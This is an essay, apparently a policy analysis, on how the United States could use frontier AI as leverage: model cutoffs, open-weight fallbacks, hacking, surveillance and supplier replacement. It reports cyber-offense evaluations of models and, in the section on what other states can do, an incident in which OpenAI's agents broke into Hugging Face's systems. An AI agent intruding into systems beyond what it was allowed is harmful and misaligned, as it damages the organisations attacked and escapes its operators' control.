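A state joins by signing a declaration, which is a political commitment, not a treaty. Members pledge to cooperate on supply chains and investment, to reduce dependence on suppliers that could coerce them, and to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the hands of "countries of concern". In practice this mainly means relying less on China, whose rare-earth controls are an example of the danger. The declaration sets no penalties, but a member that bought Chinese data-centre equipment could expect the United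 States to object.

Membership does not guarantee access to American models. Britain's membership did not exempt it from the June 12 order, and the EU signed while its officials needed a licence to use Fable 5. Joining may still make sense for a government that wants American investment or help finding minerals outside China. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the American ones, told Axios that governments were deciding to join the group, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

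### A new lever or a domestic dispute?

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration when the letter arrived. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In February and March 2026 the administration declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In late August a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record for those measures as "slim". The case makes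 it more plausible that a domestic quarrel played a part in the export order, though it did not concern that order.

Other facts support that reading. The shutdown affected American customers as well as foreign ones, and Washington is not known to have demanded anything from another government in return for restoring access. It lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

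The order was also expensive for the United States. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, had recently filed confidentially to go public. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that such valuations depend on customers worldwide adopting the companies' best models. A government that often withdrew those models would drive away customers who help pay for the next ones.

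But even if the quarrel was domestic, every other government lost access because of it, with no warning and no say. The Commerce Department also kept the power to cut off access again. A grudge against Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6, although that delay affected Americans too.

The order harmed American users partly because Anthropic lacked the technology to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Once developers can do this reliably, the government could cut off foreigners, or the citizens of one country, without cutting off Americans. A future order would then do less harm to the United States, which would make the threat of one more credible.

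The episode is good evidence that a single American cabinet secretary can cut off a frontier model worldwide within hours by sending a letter to one company, on legal grounds that no court has tested. It is much weaker evidence that the threat of a cutoff could force another state to change its policy. A ministry that lost Fable 5 on June 12 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same evening, and few institutions depended yet on either of the two models that were cut off.

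## What frontier AI would add to existing leverage

Frontier AI would give the United States much more leverage if other countries came to depend on models they could not easily replace. It could also give the United States power over countries that buy no American models, by improving its hacking, surveillance and industry.

### Nothing to stockpile

A customer of a hosted model keeps the answers it gets, such as a program the model has written, but has no copy of the model to run after a cutoff. It also can't stockpile answers to questions it hasn't asked yet, whereas Chinese factories bought years' worth of lithography machines before the rules tightened, and Huawei used stored chips for months. A cutoff can also come with very little warning. Key writes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the June order. Cloud email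 can be cut off in the same way, so AI mainly extends this weakness to more kinds of work.

The obvious way round this is to use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run a copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy. Storing a copy costs little, but running it takes chips. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 14 H100 chips, which takes two ordinary AI servers. A ministry could afford that for a few users, but a whole civil service would need far more. Buying new chips may require an American licence, though chips already installed would keep working. The stored model would also fall further behind the newest models each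 month.

### One refusal, many sectors

A ban on lithography machines hits chip factories first, but an order to a language model's developer can affect several sectors on the same day, because the same model may be writing a bank's software, summarising a hospital's records and drafting a ministry's letters. Key compares this to an outage at Amazon's cloud service, which can disrupt banks and government offices, though this disruption would be deliberate government policy. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could gradually lose control of their own policies as they rebuild core state functions around foreign platforms.

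Switching AI providers is often easy for now. A program that uses one company's model can usually move to another's after small changes and some testing, whereas replacing an identity service means registering every laptop again. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Switching will get harder as organisations let AI systems act on their files and accounts, and as the staff who used to do the work leave.

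Switching would also be harder if everyone had to do it at once. In June, only two models from one company were unavailable. If Washington blocked every American model, foreign users would all turn to the remaining suppliers, which might not have enough computing power to serve them. An Economist editorial, republished in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe.

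### Hacking countries that buy nothing

A country can refuse to buy American AI and still suffer an attack that uses it. Its ministries and power companies run much the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as everyone else's, and a state with better AI could find flaws in these systems first. A small lead may be enough. The Straits Times notes that an attacker with version 5 of a model gets in if it finds one more flaw than the defender's version 4.

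AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Some of the largest jumps it has recorded came in April 2026, from two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One of its tests simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

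Chinese models still trail the best American models at hacking. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

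AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended ministry. The leader's advantage also shrinks whenever someone fixes a flaw, because the fix protects everyone who installs it.

Countries that are slow to install security updates are exposed to a wider range of attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim only had to click once. The best AI therefore gives its owner an advantage over well-defended states, but nearly anyone can use weaker AI against badly defended ones.

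### Reading what surveillance collects

By 2011 the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year. If an analyst spent one minute on each, it would take about 2,300 people working full time to read them all. If each message were 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), a model could read them all by processing 250 billion tokens. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token test run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, which works out to about $210,000 for the whole year. The real cost would be higher, because test runs reread much of the same text and developers charge less for that, but even ten times as much would be a small sum for an intelligence agency.

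A model that read every collected message could still misjudge which ones matter. If one message in 10,000 mattered and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, analysts would get about 100 false leads for every real one. This kind of reading also doesn't require the best AI. China and Russia could use open-weight models on whatever they collect, so the American advantage would still come mainly from the companies and cables that supply the data. Hosted models add to that supply. A trade ministry that uses a hosted American model to improve its negotiating paper sends the paper to an American company, and the US government could probably demand it under the laws that cover cloud providers.

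AI might also help agencies read data they have stored but cannot yet decrypt. On December 2, 2026, the NSA called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The agency said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. But the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

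The published research supports the joint statement. An internal version of Claude found a new way for a future quantum computer to attack two encryption standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that three accompanying papers support the security of this type of encryption. *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz) adds that nobody has found a practical way to break RSA, which protects online banking, and that AI can also help improve encryption. But an agency that found a practical attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and the companies' private warnings suggest that the US government would hear of such a discovery before other governments.

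### Replacing other countries' chokepoints

The United States holds back partly because other countries can hurt it. It suspended the Affiliates Rule because of China's control of rare earths, and American chip companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If AI helped American companies replace these suppliers within a few years, the suppliers' governments would lose their best means of retaliation. The United States could then cut those countries off with much less harm to itself.

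Most of the evidence that AI could help a country replace a supplier comes from work that needs no factory. For example, Metz reports that in early September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system solved a famous mathematics problem that carried a million-dollar prize. AI might similarly find a better solvent for separating rare earths or a magnet that needs less dysprosium, but someone would still have to build the plant, get permits and learn to run it. If replacing a supplier took ten years, including three years of research, doing the research ten times faster would cut the total only to 7.3 years. If six of the ten years were research, as they might be for an EUV machine, the total would fall to 4.6 years.

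China could use AI in the same way to replace ASML's machines and Nvidia's chips, so faster engineering would favour the United States only if its AI were clearly better. Faster engineering is the most speculative way for AI to add to American power, but it would also change the most, because it would remove a restraint that now protects even states Washington dislikes.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

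In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures. Raschka takes an open model's score on a broad index of tests and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

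The gap is wider in hacking. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have run the open models through services that made them perform worse. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models could fall nine months behind because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American developers were making it harder to train new models on their models' answers, a method called distillation.

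How much a lag matters depends on how fast models improve. One measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, a model that is *g* months behind can do tasks 2^(−g/d) times as long as the leader's:

| Lag | Length doubles every four months | Length doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 50% | 71% |
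| Seven months | 30% | 55% |
| Nine months | 21% | 46% |

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months and the leading model can do 16-hour tasks, a model four months behind can do eight-hour tasks and one seven months behind can do tasks of just under five hours. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the eight-month rate for hacking tasks.

These calculations are only illustrative. The measured lags come from test scores, not task lengths, and a model that can do tasks half as long is not necessarily half as useful. The lags also leave out unreleased models. If American agencies get a new model a month before the public does, as the June 2026 executive order allows, a four-month lag becomes five months and the share falls from 50% to 42%.

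For most office work, a lag of this size hardly matters. A person can translate a letter or summarise a report in less than five hours, so in this example a model seven months behind could do either task too. The lag matters more in hacking, where the two sides compete directly and the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Even if the lag stayed at seven months, it could become more serious over time. A year later, at the same rate, the leading model could do 128-hour tasks and the trailing model 38-hour ones.

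The alternatives are cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Some alternatives also come from outside China. France's Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. American companies therefore risk losing customers for good if Washington makes them unreliable suppliers, and Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is overseas. But companies can stop publishing their weights, and Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to publish theirs, so a state that relies on open models can keep the ones it has but cannot count on getting better ones.

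### What other states can do

The Straits Times expects the United States to keep the best AI for itself, offer allies the next best and sell a weaker version to everyone else. It compares this to the United States keeping the F-22 fighter for itself and selling its allies the F-35. According to Key, *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, also foresees tiers, with most EU countries in the second and Britain in the top one because of its intelligence alliance with the United States.

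States that are not superpowers could pool their computers and build or adapt models together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a real choice between the two. *Europe 2031* goes further and calls a coalition that includes Britain the only plausible way to keep enough leverage.

The gap in computing power is a good reason to doubt that such a coalition could match American models. Even if Europe tripled its computing power, it would have only a fifth of what the United States has now, and US export law would cover many of its chips. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, regards AI independence as unattainable and recommends partnerships in which each member contributes what it does best. Chatham House suggests that middle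 powers develop smaller models that need less computing power. It also defends aligning with Washington when a state does so from a strong position, as it thinks the United Arab Emirates did.

Pooling makes more sense as insurance. Shared data centres running a good open-weight model could keep hospitals and ministries working after a cutoff, even if those centres could never train a rival to Fable 5. Members would have to agree beforehand on who gets computing time in a crisis, and they would still be exposed to hacking by a state with better models.

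A state can also prepare an open-weight fallback on its own if it has a stored model, enough chips and staff who have practised the switch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in an emergency in July 2026, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that defences that stop one attack can also stop millions of others. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Attackers can use the same models, and AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards easily.

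Bargaining works best for a state that controls something the United States needs. After the Second World War, the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme, then resumed cooperation in the 1950s once Britain had developed its own technology. The EU got less from joining Pax Silica. France dropped its objections, Reiners reports, after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. The EU got no promise of access to American models. Countries with spare electricity have something new to offer, because AI companies are short of places to build data centres. A host government could shut down a data centre, which would give it some leverage, but it could not make the developer keep a model running there.

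The main alternative to bargaining case by case is a treaty that guarantees access. In June 2026 the G7 governments discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", but US controls have only tightened since, according to Reiners. A useful treaty would require several months' notice before a cutoff, so that a ministry had time to move its office work to another model, and would send disputes to an arbitrator. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it would most likely give for a cutoff. A stronger treaty would put a copy of the model on servers in the partner's territory, so that the partner could keep using it during a dispute. Developers would resist because the copy could be stolen.

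Some states may prefer to buy from both superpowers. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, advises Southeast Asian countries to keep a balance because aligning with one side would reduce their options and put them in danger. Buying from both gives them another supplier after a cutoff, but American rules on chips already make the balance harder to keep. Most governments would do best to start with a tested open-weight fallback, since they can set one up without anyone's agreement.

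### The five questions applied to AI

Frontier AI has already made it possible for a cutoff to take effect faster. Withdrawing a hosted model stops the work that depends on it the same day, while refusing to sell a country advanced chips may take years to slow its AI work, because the chips it already has keep running.

The further ahead American models are, the longer a country cut off from them would take to replace them. Most office users can now switch to another model within days or weeks, but some work would have no substitute if open-weight models fell years behind or their developers stopped releasing them. The size of the lead also affects how much the United States risks by ordering a cutoff. It now risks its companies' foreign sales and retaliation from countries that supply its factories. If the lead grew, foreign customers would have fewer alternatives, and retaliation would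 do less harm if AI helped replace those suppliers.

AI hardly changes who can order a cutoff or what recourse the target has. The Commerce Department could already restrict chips on its own authority, and the June order showed that it would try to do the same with models. A foreign government can still ask for a licence, go to an American court or bargain, and it has no more right to a say than before.

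All five questions are about a supply that someone can cut off. Hacking and surveillance do not depend on such a supply, so a state that had replaced every American product could still be exposed to both.
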